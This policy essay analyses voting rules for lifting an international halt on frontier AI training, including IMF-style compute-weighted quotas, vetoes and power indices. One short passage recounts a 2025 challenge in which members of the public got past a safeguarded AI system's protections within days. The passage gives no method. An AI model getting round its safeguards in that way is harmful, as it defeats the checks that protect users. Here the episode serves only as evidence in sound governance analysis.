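# Weighting votes by compute or great-power status in decisions to lift an AI halt

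## What an AI halt is and what a rule for lifting it must settle

An AI halt is an international agreement that forbids training AI systems above a stated scale until the parties change or end the agreement. Lifting the halt, or resumption, means deciding to allow some or all of the forbidden training again. Researchers and campaigners have published several proposals for such an agreement since 2023, mostly because they worry that people could lose control of very capable AI systems or use them to do harm on a large scale. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that the drafters have concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end.

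Before lifting an AI halt, governments would have to agree on how to make that decision. States differ enormously in how much computing power they hold. Some possible rules would give more say to states with more of it, or with more advanced AI. Others would require the consent of both the United States and China. The argument for such rules is that a halt would achieve little unless the states able to break it accept its terms. The worry is that those states, and the companies in them, also stand to gain most from lifting it.

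### Training runs and how to measure them

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. A computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. A frontier training run produces a model at least as capable as the best existing models.

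The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. An H100, a chip for AI work that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Large runs achieve well under that because the chips spend time waiting for data from one another. If they reach 40 per cent of the maximum, a run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, would take a single H100 almost 800 years and ten thousand of them about a month.

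Developers also need many chips to hold a model in memory. A model with 10^12 parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so just storing it takes 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training takes far more chips, which have to exchange results constantly over fast connections, so frontier runs happen in large, purpose-built data centres. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a centre that draws a gigawatt of power, and about 4 months as the fastest anyone has built a frontier facility. Such buildings are hard to hide, which is a large part of why a halt on training looks enforceable.

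Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. A state's compute holdings are the AI chips that count as its own, added up in this unit. A vote weighted by compute would use these holdings, while a halt would set its limit in FLOP, which measure the computation in a piece of work.

### What a halt would forbid

Most proposals center on a training limit, an amount of computation above which a training run is forbidden or monitored. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wanted to forbid general AI systems that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, unless someone could guarantee their safety. Its proposal also covered models with more than 10^12 parameters and models that their developers expected to be more capable than GPT-4. It left out narrow systems, such as those that read medical images. GPT-4 was a natural benchmark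 in 2024, but a new agreement would need an updated threshold.

People could keep using the models they already had. Finke assumes that deployment of systems at least as powerful as today's would probably remain unrestricted. Finke adds that even a computation limit below the amounts in common use would not stop AI progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving. A fixed limit therefore becomes less restrictive as methods improve, and the states with the power to raise it may need to lower it.

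Resumption need not happen all at once either. Finke envisions gradual increases in the limit, and distinguishes a relaxation condition, which permits an increase, from a termination condition, which permanently ends the agreement. The members would then use their voting rule many times, perhaps every year or two, and a state that was outvoted once could expect another vote.

No AI halt is in force as of December 2026. Individual companies have paused some of their own work, and each decides when to resume. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress to give the US government the power to stop development temporarily,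 as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he will reintroduce it in January.

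There is even less agreement among governments. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), although he and President Xi Jinping did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The discussion below of voting to lift a halt is therefore planning for an agreement that does not exist and that the leading AI power currently rejects.

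### The conditions and the judge

Proposals for a halt usually come with conditions for ending it. The best known are in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published that October. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists reach a wide consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

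Someone would have to judge whether the world had met either condition. They would need to decide which scientists count, how many could dissent before there was no consensus, and whether the public had bought in if polls showed strong support in one large country and strong opposition in another. A one-sentence public appeal could hardly settle these questions, but a treaty would have to settle them or name a body that could.

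Finke's paper shows why better drafting would not remove the need for a judge. It grades seven types of condition on accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real risk), verifiability, how much sovereignty it leaves to the signatories, and precedent. An expiry date scores high on verifiability but low on accuracy, because anyone can check the date but it is unrelated to the danger. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but it is harder to verify. A condition that no AI accidents occur could be manipulated, because an opponent of resumption could arrange one.

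The paper illustrates the difficulty with a case from 2025. Researchers paid testers to try to make an AI system with new safeguards produce harmful output on ten test cases. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A body that had taken the first trial as proof of safety would have voted on evidence that the public challenge soon contradicted.

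Signatories might appoint a council of experts to make such decisions. Finke suggests that it could estimate whether the agreement would substantially reduce the likelihood of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. But governments might reject its answer because of disagreements that no expert can settle. One may worry mainly about mass unemployment and another about human extinction, and some will tolerate more risk than the council does. Finke therefore doubts that states would join an agreement that bound them to a council's verdict.

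The existing proposals differ widely on who would decide. PauseAI wanted an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs, but gave no voting rule for it. Amodei and Sanders would leave the decision to American authorities. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people and has written that "society will have to decide" how far those limits should go, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

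Conditions for lifting a halt can also shift power between states without mentioning votes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which one condition is the creation of a single, globally monitored AI project. Finke points out that if such a condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the halt in force by refusing to join.

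### How existing treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. These treaties rely on expiry dates and rights of withdrawal, and none sets out criteria that, once met, would end the treaty.

START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, had a term of 15 years with an option to extend. Its successor, New START, was extended once, for five years, and has now expired. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and the United States left in 2002. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, notice from any one party would end the whole treaty within two years, and Japan eventually gave notice. These clauses deal with a government that wants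 to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose, and are of little help to governments that think the purpose may have been achieved and need to find out whether the others agree.

If a treaty does not say how it can be ended, general treaty law applies. Under Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. If a halt treaty had no rule for lifting the halt, any member, however small, could therefore block a formal end to it.

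Finke recommends a five-year limit on training computation, assuming that the NATO countries and China sign it. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The signatories would have to agree to the conditions, because Finke expects that an organisation acting alone would make them too lax or too strict for some members. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or terminate it. Any signatory could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on the time a state outside the agreement might need to build a data centre and catch up.

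Finke offers all this as one worked scenario, and the grades behind it are qualitative judgments. In a brief aside, the part most relevant to voting, Finke writes that if agreement among all signatories seems too unlikely, the treaty could name a subset whose agreement is enough. Finke does not say which states belong in that subset.

### The five parts of a decision rule

Any rule for lifting a halt has to settle five things:

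- Who votes. It could be every state in the world, the signatories, a smaller council, or only the states that have frontier AI.
- How the votes are weighted. States may have one vote each, or their votes may rise with their compute holdings (compute-weighted voting) or with some other quantity.
- The required majority, which is the share of the votes that a proposal needs in order to pass.
- Who holds a veto, the ability of one member to block a decision by itself. A treaty can grant it by name. A member can also have one simply because the others cannot reach the required majority without it.
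- The default, which is what happens if the members take no decision. Either the halt continues or it lapses.

A small example helps show how the rules differ. Five states have joined a halt and together hold 100 units of compute. A has 75, B has 15, C has 4, and D and E have 3 each. A and B loosely represent the United States and China, but the figures are illustrative.

If each state has one vote and a simple majority is enough, C, D and E, which together hold only 10 of the 100 units of compute, can lift the halt against the wishes of A and B. If votes are proportional to compute, A can lift it alone.

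If each state again has one vote, a simple majority decides, and B has a veto, the veto's effect depends on whether members vote to lift the halt or to renew it. If the halt continues until members vote to lift it, B can keep it in force even when A, C, D and E vote to lift it. If the halt lapses after five years unless members vote to renew it, B can make it lapse even when A, C, D and E vote to renew it.

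A veto allows a member to preserve the default outcome but not to change it. A government that fears a hasty resumption can therefore accept vetoes if the halt continues by default, but should be alarmed by them if the halt expires unless members vote to extend it.

Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 show how a consensus rule favours whatever is already in place. The 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block new limits. Nearly 100 of them wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the meeting agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028. If a ban had already been in place and removing it had required consensus, any one of those nearly 100 states could have kept it.

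The default matters just as much for the AI proposals. Scher and colleagues give their agreement unlimited duration, so the halt continues if nobody acts. Finke's version appears to lapse unless the signatories agree on conditions or on an extension. If all of them must agree, then E, which has 3 units of compute in the five-state example, could end the halt for everyone by refusing. If the halt is instead permanent and only unanimous consent can end it, E could keep A bound by it for as long as A was unwilling to withdraw or cheat. A, which has 75 units, is unlikely to accept that for long, and this is the practical case for weighting votes by compute.

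## Votes in proportion to compute, on the model of IMF quotas

Governments already accept weighted votes on financial matters. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, has 191 members, and each member's votes depend mostly on the size of its economy. Under compute-weighted voting, they would depend on its chips instead. The Fund's rules are precise enough to copy, but its members have found the weights very hard to change once set.

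### How an IMF member gets its votes

Every IMF member has a quota, an amount of money stated in special drawing rights (SDR). The SDR is the Fund's own unit, and its value follows a basket of five currencies. According to the IMF, the quota determines the most a member must provide to the Fund, how many votes it has, and how much it can borrow.

The formula that guides the quotas dates from 2008. It uses four figures for each member, each as a share of the total for all members:

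- GDP, which counts for 50 per cent. The IMF blends GDP at market exchange rates with GDP at purchasing-power parity, which allows for the fact that a dollar buys more in some countries than in others.
- Openness, which counts for 30 per cent: the payments that a country makes and receives across its borders for trade, income and transfers.
- Variability, which counts for 15 per cent: how far its foreign receipts and capital flows swing around their trend. This is a rough guide to how likely it is to need a loan.
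- Official reserves, which count for 5 per cent.

The Fund adds up the four weighted shares, raises the sum to the power 0.95, and rescales the results so that all members together total 100 per cent. The exponent compresses the differences between members, so if one member's combined figure is 25 times another's, the ratio falls to about 21. In the IMF's *Quota Formula* paper, Fund staff also calculated shares with an exponent of 0.925, which compresses the differences more.

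IMF members negotiate their actual quotas, using the quota formula only as a guide, and no member's quota changes without its consent.

Each member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus a number of basic votes that is the same for every member. The IMF fixes basic votes at 5.502 per cent of all members' votes combined. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, so the other 1,452 or so are basic votes, almost a third of its total. The United States has the same number of basic votes, which make up less than 0.2 per cent of its total.

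Each IMF member used to have a fixed 250 basic votes. Every general increase in quotas added quota votes but no basic votes, so basic votes shrank from about 11 per cent of the total in the 1940s to about 2 per cent. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled the number of basic votes and fixed their share of the total.

### The 85 per cent majority and the American veto

Most IMF decisions need only a majority of the votes cast. A few operational ones, such as setting the interest rate on the Fund's loans, need 70 per cent of the total voting power. The most important, including any change in quotas and amendments to the Fund's founding treaty, need 85 per cent, and amendments also need the support of three-fifths of the members. Because the two higher majorities are shares of all votes, not just those cast, abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

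In April 2017 the United States had 831,406 votes, or 16.53 per cent of the total, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). Its share is almost the same today. It can block any decision that needs 85 per cent of the votes, since all the other members together had only 83.47 per cent. Japan had the next largest share, with 6.16 per cent, followed by China with 6.09. No other member can block such a decision alone, but Japan, China and Germany could do it together.

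The United States can block much at the IMF but impose very little. Without support from smaller members, the nine largest members must all vote together to reach even a simple majority. Votes on lifting an AI halt would be distributed much more unevenly if they were weighted by compute, so rules that work tolerably at the IMF would have different effects.

### Why the shares hardly move

Members last agreed to shift quota shares in December 2010. The package doubled total quotas to about SDR 477 billion and left China, India, Russia and Brazil all among the ten largest members. Key parts needed acceptance by 113 members with 85 per cent of the votes, and in 2014 the package was still waiting for approval by the US Congress (Congressional Research Service, *IMF Reforms*, 2014). The changes took effect in January 2016, more than five years after the agreement.

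The shares have barely changed since. China produced about 9 per cent of world output at market exchange rates in 2010 and produces about 17 per cent now, but it has 6.40 per cent of quotas. Japan, whose economy is less than a quarter the size of China's, has 6.47 per cent.

Part of the reason is that shares always add up to 100 percent, so when one member's share rises, others must fall. No member has to accept a cut in its quota, so the Fund shifts shares by raising the total and giving the largest increases to members whose shares are too small. A policy brief, *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019), therefore concludes that any significant redistribution needs a larger total, which the United States must agree to.

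To double China's share of quotas to 12.8 per cent without changing any other member's quota, the Fund would have to raise total quotas by about 7.3 per cent and allot the whole increase to China. The American share of the votes would fall from 16.5 to about 15.4 per cent. A second increase of the same size would end the American veto, but it could not pass unless the United States voted for it.

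The IMF's fifteenth review of quotas ended in 2020 with no increase. In the *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2018), Fund staff had explored "dilution limits", which would cap how much of its share any member could lose.

The sixteenth review postponed any change in quota shares. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50 per cent increase for every member, which leaves the shares unchanged. The increase takes effect once members with 85 per cent of quotas consent. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent, including China and Japan, had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, with about 17.4 per cent, had not. Even if every other member had consented, the total would have reached only about 82.6 per cent.

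The original deadline was November 2024. The Fund's board has extended it several times, most recently in May 2026, when it moved the deadline to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The board can extend the deadline by a majority of the votes cast, but it cannot bring the proposal into force.

The quota increase would leave the American veto intact, and two Treasury secretaries have supported it. But Congress left it out of a spending bill in March 2026. Lawder and Shalal report that some Republicans see the increase as favouring China, because the shares are expected to be revised later under the deal. A member with a veto may thus block even a neutral change if it fears the changes that could follow.

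That later revision has also been delayed. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the Fund critically, pointed out that the Fund's ministerial committee had promised possible approaches to realignment by June 2025, then postponed them to spring 2026 and reduced them to "principles". The committee endorsed the resulting text, the Diriyah Guiding Principles, in April 2026. Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, and no member's share should undergo "excessive change" in a single review. The members also agreed to work on a new formula, according to the IMF, but have set no weights for it. A Brazilian news report, *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), attributes the deadlock to powerful members that do not want to give up influence.

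The choice of measure is also contentious. Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a Bulgarian commentary whose figures deserve some caution, puts the American share of world output in 2025 at 14.83 per cent at purchasing-power parity and China's at 19.61 per cent. If quotas matched those figures, the United States would lose its veto. But at market exchange rates the American share is about 26 per cent, and quotas based on that share would make the veto safer than it is now.

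### The same rules applied to chips

A halt treaty could copy the IMF's method, replacing the four economic figures in the quota formula with each state's compute holdings. The formula would compress the holdings with an exponent and rescale them to give each state's compute quota. Each state would receive votes in proportion to its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member.

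The table shows each state's percentage of the votes in the five-state example under several versions of the rule. The first row also shows how the 100 units of compute are divided.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes proportional to compute | 75.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Exponent of 0.95 | 72.9 | 15.8 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Exponent of 0.95, plus 5.5 per cent basic votes | 70.0 | 16.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
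| Square root (exponent of 0.5) | 48.1 | 21.5 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Proportional, with a cap of 40 per cent | 40.0 | 36.0 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The IMF's exponent lowers A's share of the votes only from 75 per cent to about 73, but it gives B a veto over decisions that need 85 per cent. If votes are proportional to compute, the other four states have exactly 85 per cent and can pass such a decision without B. With the exponent, they have 84.2 per cent and cannot.

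The third row is the closest to what the IMF does. Under it, A can lift the halt alone if a simple majority is enough. If 70 per cent is required, A needs the support of any one of the others, because its share before rounding is 69.95 per cent. If 85 per cent is required, A and B must both agree, and their combined 86 per cent is enough. C, D and E then have no effect on the result, because their combined 14 per cent is too small to block a decision. Power indices measure this kind of gap between votes and influence.

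Under the IMF's rules, with a distribution like this one, either A alone or A and B together would decide. Reducing A's share below half would take much stronger compression, with an exponent of about 0.53 or less. With an exponent of 0.5 (a square root), A has 48 per cent of the votes, and the other four states could lift the halt without it by simple majority. If lifting the halt required 85 per cent, A and B would each have a veto, and they would also need the votes of two of the three small states.

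Basic votes could have the same effect, but A would fall below half only if the treaty distributed more than 45 per cent of all votes equally, about eight times the IMF's percentage. The treaty should also set basic votes as a percentage of the total from the start, because the number of chips grows faster than IMF quotas ever did, and a fixed number of basic votes would soon be a tiny share of the total.

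The IMF does not cap a member's votes. A treaty that did would have to say what happens to the excess. In the last row of the table, A keeps 40 votes, and the other four states share its 35 excess votes in proportion to their compute. B's share rises from 15 to 36 per cent, although it has no more chips than before. If the treaty cancelled the 35 votes instead, A would still have 40 of the remaining 65, or 62 per cent. A cap therefore has to apply to the final shares, and it mostly benefits the second-largest state.

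Compression and caps also have a side effect that proportional votes lack: they reward a bloc that spreads its chips over several member states.

The IMF reviews quotas at least every five years, which would be far too slow for votes based on compute. Suppose that B doubles its compute every year for five years while the other four states increase theirs by half each year. B would end with about 43 per cent of all compute and A with 51. Under the old weights, B would still have 15 per cent of the votes, and if the IMF's experience is a guide, A would be slow to agree to change them. Automatic updates would avoid this problem, but they would give states a constant reason to buy more chips. Slower updates would weaken that reason but protect whichever states were ahead when the treaty began.

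A treaty would also have to choose how to measure compute. H100-equivalents compare chips by speed, but memory and the connections between chips also matter for training. Counting by memory would produce different shares, and as B's position shows, a difference of one point can create or remove a veto.

### Whether the argument for quotas carries over

The case for giving large compute holders more votes rests on three claims: that they will not join without protection, that they bear most of the burden, and that the agreement depends on them for enforcement.

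The IMF offers some support for the claim about joining. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the Fund to drop its work on climate change but says the United States remains committed to a "strong, quota-based" institution. An American government that disliked the Fund's policies and had no veto might well have left. But China has also stayed, with a quota share far below its economic weight, and it agreed to a quota increase that did not raise that share. Large states will evidently accept fewer votes than strict proportion would give them when membership is useful for other reasons.

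The need for protection is also a weak argument for giving A so large a share. A state that fears a hasty resumption needs only enough votes to block one, which is just over 15 per cent if lifting the halt takes 85. A's 70 per cent is far more than protection requires and lets it decide for others. A veto is less useful against the opposite fear, that others will keep A under a halt it considers pointless, because a veto preserves the halt. But A would have another remedy if the treaty let members withdraw on notice, as Finke proposes.

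The comparison with the IMF fails on the claim about cost. A member pays its quota into a pool from which the Fund lends, an arrangement that *Quotas define members' voting rights and access to IMF financing* compares to a credit union. If the Fund makes bad loans, the members that paid in the most have the most to lose, so it makes some sense to give them the most say over lending. Even here the burden is lighter than it sounds. The US Treasury's *Treasury International Programs* budget request describes the payments as "an exchange of monetary assets" that does not add to the deficit, because the United States receives a claim on the Fund in return.

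A state's chips are not a contribution to a halt the way its quota payment is to the IMF. The halt restricts those chips, and it would work just as well if they did not exist.

Compute holdings are a poor measure of what a state gives up in a halt, which weakens the argument that large holders should have more votes because they forgo potentially valuable models. If governments let companies keep running existing models, as Finke assumes, most chips could still earn money. A state that used all 75 of its units to serve customers would give up little, while one that had set aside all 15 of its units for a frontier training run would give up almost everything it had planned. The loss also ends when the halt does, so weighting votes by it would give the most say to the states with the most to gain from resumption. The IMF's large lenders, by contrast, have a reason to be careful with the pool.

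Owning chips also does not make a state good at enforcement. The most direct way to hold back a state that breaks the agreement is to deny it new chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore matter greatly to enforcement, but a count of installed chips would give them few votes. Large holders could break the halt themselves, which is a good reason to seek their consent, but this bargaining power does not justify votes that rise with each additional chip.

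A treaty could bring the analogy with IMF quotas closer by having each state lend computing time to an international body, which would use it to test safety methods and check compliance. Votes would be proportional to the amount lent. If A lent 8 units, B lent 6, and C, D and E lent 2 each, A would have 40 per cent of the votes, B 30 per cent, and the others 10 per cent each. Under the Diriyah principles, voice in the Fund similarly entails "both rights and responsibilities".

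Unless the treaty set each state's contribution in advance, A could gain a majority by lending much more than the others. The IMF sets contributions in advance and gives no extra votes for extra money. Japan provides 18.39 per cent of the Fund's New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of standing credit lines that supplement quotas. That is more than any other member provides, but Japan's votes still follow its quota of 6.47 per cent.

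## Why a state's share of the votes is not its share of the power

Under the IMF's rules, C, D and E would have votes on lifting a halt but no influence on a decision that needs 85 per cent. Luxembourg was in the same position in the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The five larger members all had even numbers of votes, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number. If they reached 12, the proposal passed without Luxembourg. If they fell short, they had at most 10, and Luxembourg's vote would bring the total to no more than 11.

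Specialists call a member in Luxembourg's position, whose vote never makes a difference, a dummy, and a member whose vote decides every outcome a dictator. Most members of most bodies fall somewhere in between, and power indices are attempts to measure where.

### Counting the votes that matter

A state has a swing when its vote decides the result, so that the proposal passes with its support and fails without it. Five states can each vote yes or no, which gives 32 possible combinations. Suppose that votes are proportional to compute and that lifting the halt takes 85 per cent. Nine combinations are enough:

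| States in favour | Votes | States with a swing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 90 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 94 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 93 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 93 | A, B |
| A, B, C, D | 97 | A, B |
| A, B, C, E | 97 | A, B |
| A, B, D, E | 96 | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 85 | A, C, D, E |
| A, B, C, D, E | 100 | A |

In the second row, if B changed its mind, the total would drop to 79 and the proposal would fail, so B has a swing. If C changed its mind, the total would still be 90, so C has none. When all five are in favour, only A has a swing, because the total would still reach 85 if any one of the others changed its mind.

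A has nine swings, B has seven, and C, D and E have one each, 19 in all. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who proposed it in 1965, is a state's share of all the swings:

Banzhaf index of a state = its swings ÷ the swings of all states

This gives A 9/19 of the power, or 47.4 per cent, although it has three-quarters of the votes. B has 36.8 per cent of the power with 15 per cent of the votes, and C, D and E have 5.3 per cent of the power each.

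The British scientist Lionel Penrose had proposed a closely related measure in 1946. It divides a state's swings by the number of ways the other states can vote, which is 2^(n−1) for n states and 16 here. This gives the probability that the state's vote decides the outcome if every other state tosses a coin: 56 per cent for A, 44 for B and 6 for each of the others. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) advise in *A Priori Voting Power* using Penrose's measure to compare different rules, because the Banzhaf index shows only how power is divided. If three members have one vote each, each always has a third of the power on the Banzhaf index, but its chance of deciding the outcome is 50 per cent under simple majority and only 25 per cent under unanimity.

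Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had taken a different route in 1954. Imagine that the states join the yes side one at a time, in random order. The pivotal state is the one whose arrival first brings the total up to the required majority, and a state's Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of all orders in which it is pivotal. For a state i among n states, the formula is:

Shapley–Shubik index of i = the sum of s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

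The sum runs over every group of other states that cannot pass a decision without state i but can with it, and s is the number of states in the group.

At 85 per cent, C is pivotal only when A, D and E all arrive before it and B comes last. With three states before C and one after, the formula gives 3! × 1! ÷ 5!, or 6 of the 120 possible orders, which is 5 per cent. D and E each get 5 per cent too. B is pivotal when it arrives after A but not last. It arrives after A in half of the orders, including the fifth in which it comes last, so it gets 30 per cent. That leaves 55 per cent for A.

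The two indices grew out of different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover explain that Shapley and Shubik treated a vote as a game in which the winners divide a fixed prize, so their index estimates each member's likely share of it. Penrose was interested in influence over whether a proposal passes. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions have no prize to divide, because their consequences fall on everyone. Lifting a halt would be such a decision, because the risks of further training would extend beyond the states that voted for it. This favours counting swings, although the Shapley–Shubik index also has a justification that does not involve a prize.

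### Moving the required majority

The next table shows how Banzhaf shares change as the required majority rises and compute stays the same. The last column gives the number of combinations, out of 32, that would lift the halt.

| Required majority (per cent) | A | B | C, D and E, each | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 76 | 78.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15 |
| 80 | 54.5 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 12 |
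| 85 | 47.4 | 36.8 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 86 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| 92 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 5.9 | 7 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

With a threshold of 70 per cent, A is a dictator. At 76 per cent, A is one vote short and needs any one of the other states. B then has exactly as much power as E, although it has five times as many chips, because either one's votes are enough. At 80 per cent, A needs B or two of the small states.

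A change of one percentage point, to 86 per cent, would make C, D and E dummies, with no influence on the decision, because A could not succeed without B and the two of them would need nobody else. The treaty would still describe the rule as weighted voting among five states, but the rule would work as a dual key, in which a decision needs the consent of two named states.

Raising the required majority therefore helps small states at some levels and hurts them at others. Their share of the power rises until the majority reaches 80, falls to zero at 86, and recovers at 92, when A and B together no longer have enough votes.

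Coleman separated two kinds of power that the Banzhaf index combines. A member's power to block is the proportion of passing combinations that it could defeat by changing its vote. Its power to pass, which Coleman called the power to initiate action, is the proportion of failing combinations that it could rescue. He measured how easily the body can act by the proportion of all combinations that pass. In the example, A can always block, so the table omits the column for its power to block.

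| Required majority (per cent) | A's power to pass | B's power to pass | B's power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 33 |
| 85 | 39 | 30 | 78 |
| 86 | 33 | 33 | 100 |

Each increase in the required majority reduces A's power to pass a decision and adds nothing to its power to block one, which it had from the start. A government in A's position that worries about a premature resumption therefore loses nothing from the higher majority, while one that expects to want resumption before its rivals do loses two-thirds of its ability to bring it about. If the halt lapses unless members vote to renew it, the same figures apply to renewal, and B's perfect score for blocking at 86 per cent means B can end the halt alone.

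### The IMF's vetoes, measured

The economist Dennis Leech applied these measures to the distribution of votes in the IMF in 1999, when its Board of Governors had 178 members. The United States had 17.55 per cent of the votes and Japan had 6.3 per cent. In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (2002) found that when a simple majority was enough, the United States had 25.4 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index and Japan had 5.55 per cent. When a decision needed 85 per cent of the votes, the two had almost equal power, at 3.57 per cent each.

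When a decision needs an 85 per cent majority, the United States can block every proposal that would otherwise pass, but Japan can block almost as many, 99.8 per cent. So few combinations of members reach 85 per cent that losing almost any large member defeats the proposal. The American power to pass a proposal falls from 76 per cent under simple majority to about a thousandth of one per cent under the 85 per cent rule. Leech concludes that the United States would have more influence if the Fund decided everything by simple majority, even though it would lose its veto.

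John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the talks that created the Fund, had made the same argument without the mathematics. In 1943 he warned the House of Lords that the four-fifths majority the Americans wanted for major decisions could let gold-producing countries stop the United States from changing the gold value of the dollar. The American view prevailed, and in 1969 the members raised the required majority from 80 to 85 per cent so that the United States could reduce its contribution without losing its veto.

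Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, repeated the exercise with current votes and 191 members and found the same pattern. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes and 23.26 per cent of the power under simple majority. When decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, its power falls to 2.90 per cent, the same share as Japan, China and Germany each have.

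Leech's figures should be read with caution. By Leech's calculation, if every member tossed a coin, a proposal that needed 85 per cent of the votes would pass about once in 80,000 attempts. Yet the governors have passed several such proposals, including the quota increase of 2023, because members negotiate before they vote and most proposals that reach a vote already have wide support. Leech acknowledges that formal votes at the Fund are rare, but argues that governments bargain with the voting weights in mind. This is plausible, and it means the indices describe members' bargaining positions but cannot predict how often a proposal would pass.

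### Penrose's square-root law and its test

Penrose also asked how many votes a country should have in an international assembly if every citizen is to have equal influence. In a country that elects its government by simple majority, a citizen's vote decides the election only if everyone else splits evenly. If n citizens vote independently, each as likely to vote one way as the other, the probability of this is about 0.8 ÷ √n, which is about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 with 100 million. A citizen of the larger country is a tenth as likely to affect how that country votes, so its representative should have ten times the influence in the assembly, although its population is 100 times larger. In general, a country's power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population.

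Penrose's law does not justify basing votes on the square root of compute, because his argument concerns the people who elect a government, not the chips a state holds. Taking the square root would reduce the largest holders' share of the votes, bringing A down to 48 per cent, but a treaty's drafters would need some other reason for choosing it.

Even for people, the law depends on the assumption that they vote like tossed coins. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this assumption on real elections. If it were right, the typical percentage margin would shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. They fitted a curve to state-by-state margins in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and found an exponent of −0.16. Elections to Congress and the state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, also gave exponents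 much nearer to 0 than to −0.5.

To find the cause, they ran a simulation that removed the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled congressional districts at random among imaginary states. The exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin model predicts. Real electorates behave differently because national and regional changes of opinion move millions of voters in the same direction.

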